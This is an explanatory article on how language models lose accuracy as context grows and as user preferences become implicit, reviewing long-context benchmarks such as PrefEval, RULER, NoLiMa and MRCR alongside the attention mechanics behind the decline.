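# How language models lose accuracy as context grows and instructions become implicit

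## Context windows and unstated preferences

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are often less accurate when the same task sits inside a longer input. Developers call this context rot. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, warns of it and also reports top results on long inputs. Accuracy also tends to fall when a model has to infer what a user wants from hints. An assistant that is supposed to remember its user's needs faces both problems, because months of chat make a long record and the user may never have stated many of those needs plainly.

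Suppose a user tells an assistant "I don't eat meat" while planning a week of dinners, and three weeks later asks for a restaurant near the station. Another user makes the same request but has never stated a preference, only complained over several chats about meals that went badly, such as a steak that sat in the stomach all night and a burger that went back to the kitchen half eaten. Neither user wants the assistant to suggest a steakhouse.

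A useful answer requires four things. The earlier remarks must be in the text the model receives with the new request, and the model must find them there. It must then recognize them as a preference, which is easier with "I don't eat meat" than with a mention of a half-eaten burger. Finally, it must apply the preference unprompted, since the request mentions only a restaurant and a station. A failure at any of these points can lead the model to recommend the same steakhouse, so the bad answer alone does not reveal its cause.

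In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) drew up a similar list of abilities for PrefEval, their test of preference following, which means applying a user's earlier preference to a later request that does not mention it. They always include the preference in the input, but they distinguish the skill of writing a reply that fits a known preference from the initiative to use the preference at all. The kinds of error they found support this distinction. Some replies ignored the preference. Some acknowledged it and then broke it, as in the hypothetical reply "Since you don't eat meat, try the steakhouse on Station Road". Others invented a preference that the user never had, or recommended nothing.

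A model also has to recognize when a user's preference doesn't apply. For example, a user who avoids meat may be booking a table for a client who wants steak. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), one set of instructions has the model label each earlier conversation "Apply" or "Suppress" before it answers, which makes the decision a separate step.

### Tokens, windows and attention

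Models read and write text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words or whole words. For Gemini models, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the input and the reply.

In late 2026 the usual context window for a leading model is about one million tokens, or 600,000 to 800,000 words by Google's rule of thumb. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to one million. AI Central's *The million token models* traces the growth from 2023, when GPT-4 passed 32,000 tokens, to early 2026,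 when five leading models reached a million within one quarter. Meta claims ten million for its Llama 4 Scout, but according to the same newsletter, outside tests found weaker recall past the first million. The window in a chat app may also be smaller than the one on the model's data sheet. Android Authority raised this discrepancy with Google over the Gemini app.

A large window guarantees only that the text fits. The model still has to connect a few tokens, such as "I don't eat meat", with the word "restaurant" half a million tokens later, and it does this through attention. Before it writes each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. It repeats this across many layers. The model learns how to assign the weights during training, without anyone writing a rule that remarks about meat matter when restaurants come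 up. The weights add up to a fixed total, so each added token takes a share, even if an irrelevant one takes almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of preference following. Afterwards, its attention to the passage containing the preference rose by up to 4.97%, and its replies followed preferences far more often, though this doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

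### Nothing carries over by itself

Within a single chat, the assistant seems to remember because, as Anthropic explains, the software resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. The model retains nothing from one message to the next. Once a chat outgrows the window, some apps drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Either method can lose the remark about meat, since a summary of a chat about dinner plans could easily include the recipes but omit the reason for them.

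The context window resets between chats, as the software site AI Toolbox points out in its guide to Gemini. A restaurant request in a new conversation therefore arrives with no history unless a memory feature restores some. Such a feature saves information from past conversations and inserts part of it into new ones. ChatGPT has one, and *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 users about it. Developers can also use retrieval, in which software searches the stored text and places only the best matches in the model's input. The worked case suggests that preferences users only imply are at more risk of being lost. "Doesn't eat meat" is easy to save as a note, but a complaint about one bad steak may not look worth saving, and the same may be true of each later complaint.

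Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and does better work when it uses its own notes. The model's context window holds one million tokens, so some of the text must have left the window during these tasks and been kept only as notes or summaries, if at all.

### From plain statement to scattered hints

Explicit preferences are wants that the user states outright. Implicit preferences are wants that the user never states, and that the model must infer from choices, reactions or reported experiences. There are degrees between the two. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, divided them into four steps for their test, RealPref. For a user who avoids meat, the steps might look like this:

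| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I don't eat meat. What should I cook this week?" |
| Mention in passing | Three messages into a chat about camping stoves: "I don't eat meat, so it's mostly beans and rice. Can a small burner cope?" |
| Hint by tone or contrast | "My cousins hovered over the ribs all afternoon. How anyone gets excited about that smell is beyond me. The peppers, though!" |
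| Experiences over several sessions | In March the user asks what to order at a steakhouse and is happy to try anything. In April the user asks how to settle a stomach after a burger. In May the user wants the recipe for a neighbour's lentil curry, "the first dinner in weeks I've finished". |

A preference mentioned in passing is still explicit, and the difficulty is in noticing it. When scattered experiences imply the preference, no single chat is enough, and the model has to combine three. Even then, there may be another explanation, such as a spoiled burger. An assistant that infers a lifelong diet from every upset stomach will be wrong fairly often, so the right answer is partly a matter of probability when the user only gives hints.

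Test designers therefore have to show that the hints are clear enough to reveal the preference. Guo and colleagues gave people a four-option question and only the conversations that contained the hints. These participants chose correctly 98% of the time for hints from tone and 96% for hints from scattered experiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, did about as well, so vagueness doesn't explain poor scores on the same hints inside a long history.

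"Implicit" means different things in different tests. In one of PrefEval's two implicit forms, the user accepts some of the assistant's suggestions and rejects others. In the other, the user mentions the preference in one sentence of a chat about something else. Guo and colleagues object that this second form is explicit, and cite a PrefEval user who asks for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance. By the definitions above they are right, so a drop from "explicit" to "implicit" in one test cannot be directly compared with a drop in the other.

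### What grows along with a context

Researchers lengthen an input with filler, text that the answer does not need. This rarely changes the length alone. Usually several things move together:

- the total number of tokens;
- the position of the evidence, meaning how much text comes before it;
- its distance from the question, meaning how much text comes after it;
- the number of similar statements, among them rival statements, which resemble the needed evidence but point to a different answer (the user's brother, say, who eats meat but no fish);
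- the number of turns, each turn being a user's message and the reply to it.

When the question comes last, the text before the evidence and the text after it make up nearly the whole input. If an experimenter keeps the total length fixed and moves the evidence toward the beginning, the evidence also moves farther from the question. The experimenter cannot tell from that test alone which of the two changes caused any loss of accuracy.

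PrefEval normally puts the preference at the very start and the question at the end, with unrelated real chats in between. Ten turns of this filler come to about 3,000 tokens, and 300 turns to about 103,000. The preference's position stays fixed while tokens, turns and distance from the question all increase together, so the test can show that accuracy falls but not which of the three is responsible. RealPref holds total length constant in one comparison, using two histories of 142,000 tokens each. In the first, the filler is scattered among the user's own chats, while in the second, 105,000 tokens of filler come after the user's last chat. GPT-5 scored lower on the second, and total length cannot be the reason.

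Some factors in a longer context can help. When Zhao and colleagues scattered more preferences on other topics through a conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original preference more often. Adding a contradictory preference earlier in the conversation also gave better results than the original alone. They suspect that repeated mentions of preferences draw the model's attention to all of them. Experiments on context rot differ mainly in which of these factors they hold fixed, so two that seem to disagree may have varied different factors.

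### How researchers score the answers

Scoring can be mechanical for planted facts. A researcher hides the sentence "The spare key is under the blue pot" in a long text, asks the model where the key is, and has a program check the reply for "blue pot". This method, called exact match, is easy to run and requires no subjective judgment, but it doesn't work for restaurant recommendations, where many different replies would be good.

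Multiple-choice questions can be scored mechanically. For example, a question might offer four restaurants, of which one suits the user. This format also makes the task easier, because the options show what kind of difference matters and the model no longer has to bring up diet unprompted. Sometimes the options give the answer away. If three are steakhouses and one is a vegetarian café, someone who knows nothing about the user could reasonably guess the café. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by withholding the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. On true-or-false questions, which present a single option and leave nothing to compare, it scored 54.6%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

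PrefEval shows that models can be much better at picking the option that fits a user's preference than at following that preference in their own recommendations. When the user had explicitly stated a preference about 3,000 tokens earlier, six models from 2023 and 2024 picked the right option between 42% and 74% of the time. When writing their own recommendations at that distance, most of the models in the study respected the preference in fewer than 10% of replies.

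Researchers usually grade free-form replies with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written scale. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet answer four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it violated the preference, acknowledged it, made one up, and was helpful. They checked 200 of the verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong. Guo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 give marks from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality. On 100 replies, its marks had a correlation of 0.878 with a human's, where 1 would mean the two sets of marks rose and fell together perfectly. This is good evidence that the judge ranks replies much as a person would, but weaker evidence that a given mark means what it seems to mean. Every awareness mark above 1 requires the reply to mention the preference, so an assistant that listed three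 excellent vegetarian restaurants without saying why could score badly for awareness.

Using the scoring methods together helps to locate a failure. Guo and colleagues suggest reading low scores on choice questions as a sign that the model did not find or recognize the preference. If it chooses well but its free replies show no awareness of the preference, it is failing to use the preference unprompted. If it states the preference and then recommends something that conflicts with it, it has failed to apply the preference to its answer.

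A reminder is a sentence added to the prompt that tells the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. On PrefEval's restaurant questions, with ten turns in between, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference 7% of the time without a reminder and 91% with one. The model could evidently find and understand the preference, but it rarely used it without the reminder. With 300 turns in between, Gemini followed the preference only 5% of the time even with the reminder, most likely because it could no longer find the preference. At that length, the reminder raised the rate for OpenAI's o1-preview, another model from 2024, from 14% to 98%.

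## Finding facts hidden in long text

Planting a sentence about a spare key in an unrelated text, and then asking where the key is, makes a simple hidden-fact test. Greg Kamradt made the method popular in 2023 with a sentence about San Francisco that he slipped into a collection of Paul Graham's essays. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, replaced it with a sentence that a program can generate in endless variations. Their simplest version works like this:

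1. The tester picks a length, say 32,000 tokens, and fills it with essays.
2. Somewhere in the essays, the tester inserts "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345."
3. After the last essay comes the question: what is the special magic number for long-context?
4. A program checks whether the reply contains 12345.
5. The tester repeats all this with other numbers and other lengths, and often with the sentence at other depths in the text.

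The number in the planted sentence is arbitrary, so the model has to get it from the input rather than from training. The model can find the right place by matching words, because the question repeats the planted sentence almost word for word. By 2024 the test had become too easy to separate good models from bad ones. Nearly all of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested scored almost perfectly on it, including several that did badly on everything else in their study.

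### The weak middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, used real questions and varied where the answer stood. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave the model a stack of short Wikipedia passages with each. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search program picked the others because they were close to the topic but lacked the answer, so this filler was harder to ignore than random essays. The researchers then reordered the stack and left everything else alone. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as follows:

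| Position of the passage with the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% |
| 5th | 57.2% |
| 10th | 53.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% |
| 20th | 63.2% |

These scores form a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it was given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when it had no passages and relied on what it had learned in training. When the answer was in the middle of the stack of passages, the model did slightly worse than with no passages.

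The first passage is the farthest from the question but gave the best score, so distance alone can't explain the differences in accuracy. Researchers have since looked for the cause in attention and in training. Extra length reduced accuracy most when the answer was in the middle. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window on sets of 10 and 30 passages. Going from 10 to 30 lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points when the answer came first and by about 10 points when the answer was near the middle.

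The U was much shallower in some models. The accuracy of Claude 1.3, also from 2023, stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the answer was among 20 passages. Claude 1.3 was also nearly perfect at a simpler task, looking up one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs of codes. GPT-3.5-Turbo was again less accurate on this task when the code was in the middle of the list. GPT-4 scored higher than the other models on a smaller set of the Wikipedia questions, but its scores still formed a U.

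The researchers also tried putting the question both before and after the text, so that the model processed the text with the question already in context. This made the code lookup almost perfect but hardly changed the results on Wikipedia passages. In a conversation, the question normally comes only after the relevant information. A user may say "I don't eat meat" weeks before asking for a restaurant, when nothing in the text yet indicates that the remark will matter.

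### Claimed length and effective length

Hsieh and colleagues therefore combined the simple test with harder ones in RULER, a set of 13 tasks that they could stretch to any length. In some of the harder tasks, the text contains several magic numbers and the model must return one or all of them. In another, the text contains a scattered chain of statements (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2) and the model must list every variable that equals 12345. In others, the model must find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question whose supporting paragraph sits among unrelated ones. The researchers ran 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

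They then defined a model's effective length as the longest of these inputs on which its average over the 13 tasks stays above 85.6%. That figure is the score of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. A selection of their results, with K for thousand and M for million tokens, shows how far effective length could fall short of the developer's claim:

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
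|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9% | 94.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 95.5% | 87.4% | 77.0% |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

Effective length is a useful correction to the advertised context length, but it is a crude measure. A single cutoff mixes a model's overall ability with the accuracy it loses as context grows, and only that loss is context rot. Llama 3.1 8B scored less than a point below the threshold at 64,000 tokens, so its effective length is half that of the larger Llama 3.1 model. At 128,000 tokens, however, it scored more than ten points higher than the larger model. LWM 7B falls below the threshold at every length because it is weak at the tasks even in short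 contexts, but it lost 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2 72B lost 43.

Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed window of 200,000 tokens. When they replaced the essays with other magic-number sentences, its accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points. Its wrong answers were often numbers from close to the right sentence, which suggests that it found roughly the right place but could not pick out the right sentence. An assistant could make the same kind of mistake in a long chat where the user, a brother and two cousins all have different diets.

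Yi-34B also copied from its prompt when inputs were long. The prompt for the common-words task begins with a worked example. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of the model's output was copied from that example's answer, which never happened on short inputs.

### When the question and the fact share no words

All of these magic-number tasks let the model search for the words of the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that help. In one item, the planted sentence places a character named Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The answer is Yuki, because the opera house is in Dresden. The planted sentence doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to supply that link from its own knowledge.

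This makes the fact implicit in much the same way as an unstated preference. Nobody in the text states that Yuki has been to Dresden, just as the user who sent back a half-eaten burger never stated a diet. Another NoLiMa item is even closer to the restaurant case, with a planted sentence that identifies a character as vegan and a question about who can't eat fish. The inference about Dresden is safer than most inferences about users, though, since someone who lives beside the opera house has certainly been to the city.

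GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The short-text score shows that it could recall where the opera house was and draw the inference, but it did so less reliably when the sentence about Yuki was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of text. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens.

Accuracy can fall sharply when only the question changes and the length stays at 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, found the planted sentence 98.5% of the time when the question used the sentence's own words. Its accuracy fell to 56.2% when the question required one step of inference, as in the Dresden example, and to 25.9% when it required two, as would a question about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden. Testing with only the direct question would therefore overstate how well Llama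 3.3 handles 32,000 tokens.

Small models are still very bad at finding facts hidden in long text. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes scores from November 2026 for two open models small enough to run on a good laptop. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and they already scored low at 4,000 tokens, so length explains only part of their poor results.

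### Where the best scores stand

The leading models of late 2026 are tested on a much harder retrieval task, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, including several identical requests. In an example from *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), the user repeatedly asks for a riddle about cars, among other requests such as a formal letter about erasers. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat the sixth car riddle word for word, with a random string of letters in front.

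MRCR has versions with two, four or eight identical requests, in length bands from 4,000 to one million tokens, according to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*. In the eight-request version, usually called "8-needle", the model has to choose among eight riddles attributed to it in the conversation, all on the same topic and in the same style. Word matching finds all eight, and only their order distinguishes them, so the model has to keep count across the whole conversation.

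A program scores the reply by its similarity to the right riddle. A reply without the random string gets zero. Otherwise the score is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that match in the same order and T is the combined number of characters in the reply and the right riddle. If the model returns the wrong riddle, each text has 400 characters, and 120 of them happen to match, the score is 240/800, or 0.30. Because wrong riddles earn partial credit, an average of 74% means that at most 74% of replies were perfect, and probably fewer.

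In September 2025, Mai and Attia tested models from five companies on MRCR inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The highest average score was 0.256, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.214. But GPT-4.1 correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about whole novels, so it could evidently use long inputs for some purposes.

A year later OpenAI published these scores for the eight-request form of MRCR v2, a later version of the test:

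| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol still lost nearly 18 points between the two bands. GPT-6 Astra lost fewer than four, at lengths several times greater than those at which every model had failed a year earlier. The two sets of results used different versions of the test and ran the models differently, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but it is clearly very large. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering, and notes that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. Its table has no scores for the Claude and Gemini models. Scores from different developers would be hard to compare anyway because, as Mai and Attia point out, developers have used different versions of MRCR.

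GraphWalks, another test from OpenAI, requires the model to combine many facts. The input is a long list of links between points, such as "A leads to F" and "F leads to C", in no helpful order. The model might have to name every point exactly two steps from A. It first finds the links that start at A, then looks for the links that start at each of those points. Mai and Attia note that one pass through the text from start to finish is not enough, because some of these later links may appear earlier in the list. This is a little like inferring a diet from a steak in March, a burger in April and a curry in May, where the burger gives the model a reason to reconsider the steak. But GraphWalks states the rule for connecting the facts, while the user with the upset stomach leaves the model to work out that there is anything to connect.

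### Ordinary documents and current open models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that finding facts in long text is still a problem, at least for models that anyone can download, despite near-perfect retrieval results at a million tokens.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 such models on questions about business-style documents. Roig, who works at the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with made-up facts and generated the documents from it with templates, so a program could determine the right answer to every question. Some questions needed one fact from one document. Others required the model to count, add up or compare across many documents. A third group were traps, which asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a document left out. The right response to a trap is to say that the documents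 don't contain the answer.

Twenty-six of the models could take both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their median loss in accuracy between the two lengths was 10.4 percentage points, even though Roig reported each model at its best setting for each length. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. The only model that improved, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, scored poorly at both lengths, rising from 25% to 29%.

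Invented answers to the trap questions became more common in 19 of the 26 models and less common in seven. For some models the change came late and all at once:

| Model | Invented answers at 32K | At 128K | At 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| GLM 4.7 | 17.6% | 10.5% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |

A company that had tested GLM 4.7 only up to 128,000 tokens would have concluded that longer inputs made it more honest.

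A standard hidden-fact test cannot detect whether a model makes up answers when the text contains none, because every question has an answer planted in the text. Finding facts and declining to invent them are separate skills. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the single-document questions but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions, which had no answer in the text. An assistant like this might remember a user's diet correctly and also "remember" an allergy the user never had.

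Roig's design has a weakness as a measure of context rot. The longer inputs contain more documents, so a question such as how many contracts expire in June covers more contracts and takes more work to answer. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on questions that combine documents, but from 93% to 82% on single-document questions, where the amount of evidence stays the same. The smaller drop is the fairer estimate of the effect of length and clutter. None of the 35 models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all were released by early 2026, so the results don't carry over to a model like GPT-6 Astra.

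The other study found that models newer than those of 2023 still have trouble with facts in the middle of a text. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) mainly examined Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, but also tested two 2026 language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, for comparison. One test came from BABILong, which scatters simple statements about who went to which room through a long text and then asks where somebody is. The researchers located the sentence that gave the answer, divided each text into five equal parts, and pooled the results for inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three models did worst when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%.

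These inputs are short by 2026 standards, since 16,000 tokens would fill less than 2% of a million-token window. The results are also pooled across the three lengths, so they don't show whether the dip gets deeper as the text grows. Accuracy fell with length for all three models, both on BABILong and on a multiple-choice form of NoLiMa. On more realistic documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, but the longer documents had different questions, which may have been harder.

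These findings are consistent with OpenAI's scores, which come from different models on a different test. But they mean that the claim "language models can now read a million tokens" is true of some models on some tasks, and a person using an assistant may not know which model it runs on.

### Finding what nobody asked for

RULER and PrefEval both include Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it provides the best check on how much can be inferred from a retrieval score. It had the best RULER scores of the 17 models, but on PrefEval's restaurant questions it rarely used a preference stated only about 3,000 tokens earlier unless the prompt included a reminder.

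When the preference was about 103,000 tokens back, even the reminder failed. The same model could retrieve planted facts from longer inputs in RULER, which suggests that length alone was not the obstacle. But RULER's questions usually name the thing to look for, whereas a reminder about "preferences" shares no key words with "I don't eat meat". The model had to search for a kind of remark instead of a phrase, which is closer to answering NoLiMa's questions than to finding a magic number.

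The same caution applies to GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, because the final message in an MRCR conversation specifies what to find, such as the sixth riddle about cars. A user of an assistant built on such a model can reasonably expect a correct answer to "What did I tell you about meat?", even when the remark is hundreds of thousands of tokens back, provided the app still includes it in the input. The request for a restaurant near the station doesn't mention that remark. To avoid the steakhouse, the model has to check, without being prompted, whether anything the user said earlier affects the choice. MRCR can't measure how often a model will do this, because the test always supplies the question.

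## How attention and training could cause the loss

A model can miss a fact in its input because of how it computes attention, how it represents position, or what text it learned from. Researchers have measured parts of this explanation inside real models and proved other parts for simplified ones. The rest is conjecture, including nearly everything about preferences.

### How the evidence loses weight

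A model computes attention in many small units called heads. Before the model writes a token, each head turns the latest token into a list of numbers, the query, and every earlier token into another list, the key. The head multiplies the query and a key number by number and adds up the results, which gives that earlier token its score. Training shapes the lists so that useful tokens score high. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

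w = e^s / (e^s + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here w is the weight on the evidence, which for simplicity is a single token. Its score is s, the scores of the n other tokens are s₁ to sₙ, and e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom by e^s gives a more useful form:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−g₁) + e^(−g₂) + … + e^(−gₙ))

Each gap g is the evidence's score minus another token's score. The weight can shrink only if more tokens add terms to the denominator (dilution) or if some tokens score closer to the evidence, which makes their terms larger (competition).

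Suppose the evidence is the word "meat" in "I don't eat meat", and its attention score is 12 higher than each neutral token's. Each neutral token then gets e^(−12), or about 0.000006, times the evidence's weight, and 32,000 of them together get about 0.2 times its weight. A rival token that scores as high as the evidence, perhaps from a remark about what the user's brother eats, gets the same weight as the evidence, which equals that of about 163,000 neutral tokens.

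| Other tokens in the input | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 32,000 neutral | 0.84 |
| One million neutral | 0.14 |
| 32,000 neutral and one rival | 0.46 |
| 32,000 neutral and four rivals | 0.19 |

The first rival costs the evidence more weight than the next three together.

The formula also shows how large the gap must be to prevent dilution. If all n neutral tokens have the same gap g, then w = 1 / (1 + n × e^(−g)). Solving for the gap gives g = ln n + ln(w / (1 − w)), where ln is the natural logarithm. To keep w constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 0.7 for every doubling. To keep its weight of 0.84 in a million tokens, the evidence would have to score 15.4 above the rest instead of 12. That is a modest increase for an input 31 times as long, but nothing in softmax provides it, because a longer conversation doesn't by itself raise the score of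 the word "meat".

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured such gaps in Llama 3.1 8B, using the 1–2% of heads that do most of the retrieving. The passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 above a meaningless repeated sentence, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. The two gaps differed by 5.83 on average, so a token of same-topic text competed for attention as strongly as about 340 (e^5.83) tokens of the repeated sentence. These gaps are smaller than the 12 in the example, but they are averages over whole passages, and the most relevant token may have a larger gap.

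A low attention weight on the evidence in one head does not necessarily cause a wrong answer, because other heads may give it more weight and later layers can amplify a weak signal. But Liu (2026) reports in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that in small open models, the measured weight on the evidence predicts failure far better than context length does.

### Proofs of dispersion, and proposed corrections

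If the spread between the highest and lowest scores is limited, dilution eventually pushes every token's weight toward zero. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this for transformers, the design behind most current language models. A token gets the most weight when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, so that its gap to each of them equals the spread. The formula above then gives its maximum weight, which falls toward zero as tokens are added. The harder part of the proof shows that the spread must be limited in any transformer that has a finite vocabulary and applies softmax to the whole input.

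The proof doesn't give a length at which problems start, and that length depends heavily on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Its heads had an average spread of 5.69, which would limit any single token to less than 1% of the weight in a 32,000-token input. The widest spread was 14.78, at which a head could still put about 72% of its weight on one token out of a million. The theorem is therefore compatible with excellent retrieval at any length people now use, provided a few of the model's heads have a wide spread and respond to the right tokens.

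In the same study, a tiny model with one attention head learned to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) had already explained how training on short inputs leads to such failures. They trained transformers to report whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. In a simple one-layer model, the first symbol reliably outweighs the others combined only if its attention score exceeds theirs by more than about ln n, where n is the string's length. Strings of ten symbols require a gap of a little over 2, so a model can succeed on them without learning the gap of almost 7 that strings of 1,000 require. Transformers trained on the short strings did barely better than guessing on the long ones.

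Chiang and Cholak also built a transformer by hand that solves the task at every length. As the input grows, its attention weight on the first symbol still shrinks and its confidence falls toward 50%, but its answers stay correct because the other symbols contribute nothing to them. Dilution causes errors when the rest of the input adds noise, as it nearly always does in a trained model.

To fix this, they multiplied every attention score by log n, which widens the gaps between scores as the input grows. With this change, trained models solved the task perfectly. It also helped a small English-to-Vietnamese translation model trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens. On longer sentences, the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, the change made no real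 difference.

In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) had a small model learn a separate multiplier for each length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a logarithm. With a multiplier of c × ln n, the combined effect of n neutral tokens becomes n^(1 − c × g), which shrinks as n grows if the gap g is larger than 1/c. Models trained with a logarithmic multiplier still retrieved planted facts reasonably well at ten times their training length.

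Theorists disagree about the multiplier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that log n is the threshold in a simplified model. With a much smaller multiplier, all tokens blend together, and with a much larger one, each token attends only to itself. They note that the Qwen models use log n, while YaRN, a method for extending context windows, uses the square of log n. If the scores are random, the right multiplier is the square root of log n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a power of n for tokens placed randomly on a sphere. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, attribute the disagreement to the number of competing tokens that score close to the top, which varies between models of attention. If they are right, one multiplier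 is unlikely to suit both a chat full of remarks about food and a chat about tax returns that mentions food once.

Sharpening attention in an already trained model has worked less well. Veličković and colleagues varied the amount of sharpening with the input, which raised their tiny model's accuracy on inputs of 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Gao and colleagues sharpened attention by a fixed amount in Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell, probably because the rest of the model was trained to work with the original attention weights.

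### Distances that models rarely see in training

The score as described so far does not depend on word order. Many models, including Llama and Qwen, add position information with rotary position encoding. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair rotates 10 degrees per token, the rotations for tokens 5 and 8 differ by 30 degrees, as do those for tokens 905 and 908. The encoding therefore makes the score also depend on how far apart two tokens are, wherever they are in the text.

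That pair turns to the same angle at distances of 3 and 39, because 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30. Other pairs turn more slowly, so their angles differ between the two distances, just as a clock's hour hand differs between two times when the minute hand is in the same place. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) calls each position's combination of angles an "angular fingerprint". To lengthen the context window, developers usually slow the rotations so that distant positions stay distinguishable.

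A model also has to learn to relate tokens that are far apart, and An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that training gives it little practice. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at the maximum distance of 2,047. Even if every training text filled the context window, only a quarter of all pairs would be more than half a window apart, and many texts are shorter. In SlimPajama, a widely used open training dataset, under 20% of pairs were at least half of a 2,048-token window apart, and under 5% were at least three quarters of a window apart.

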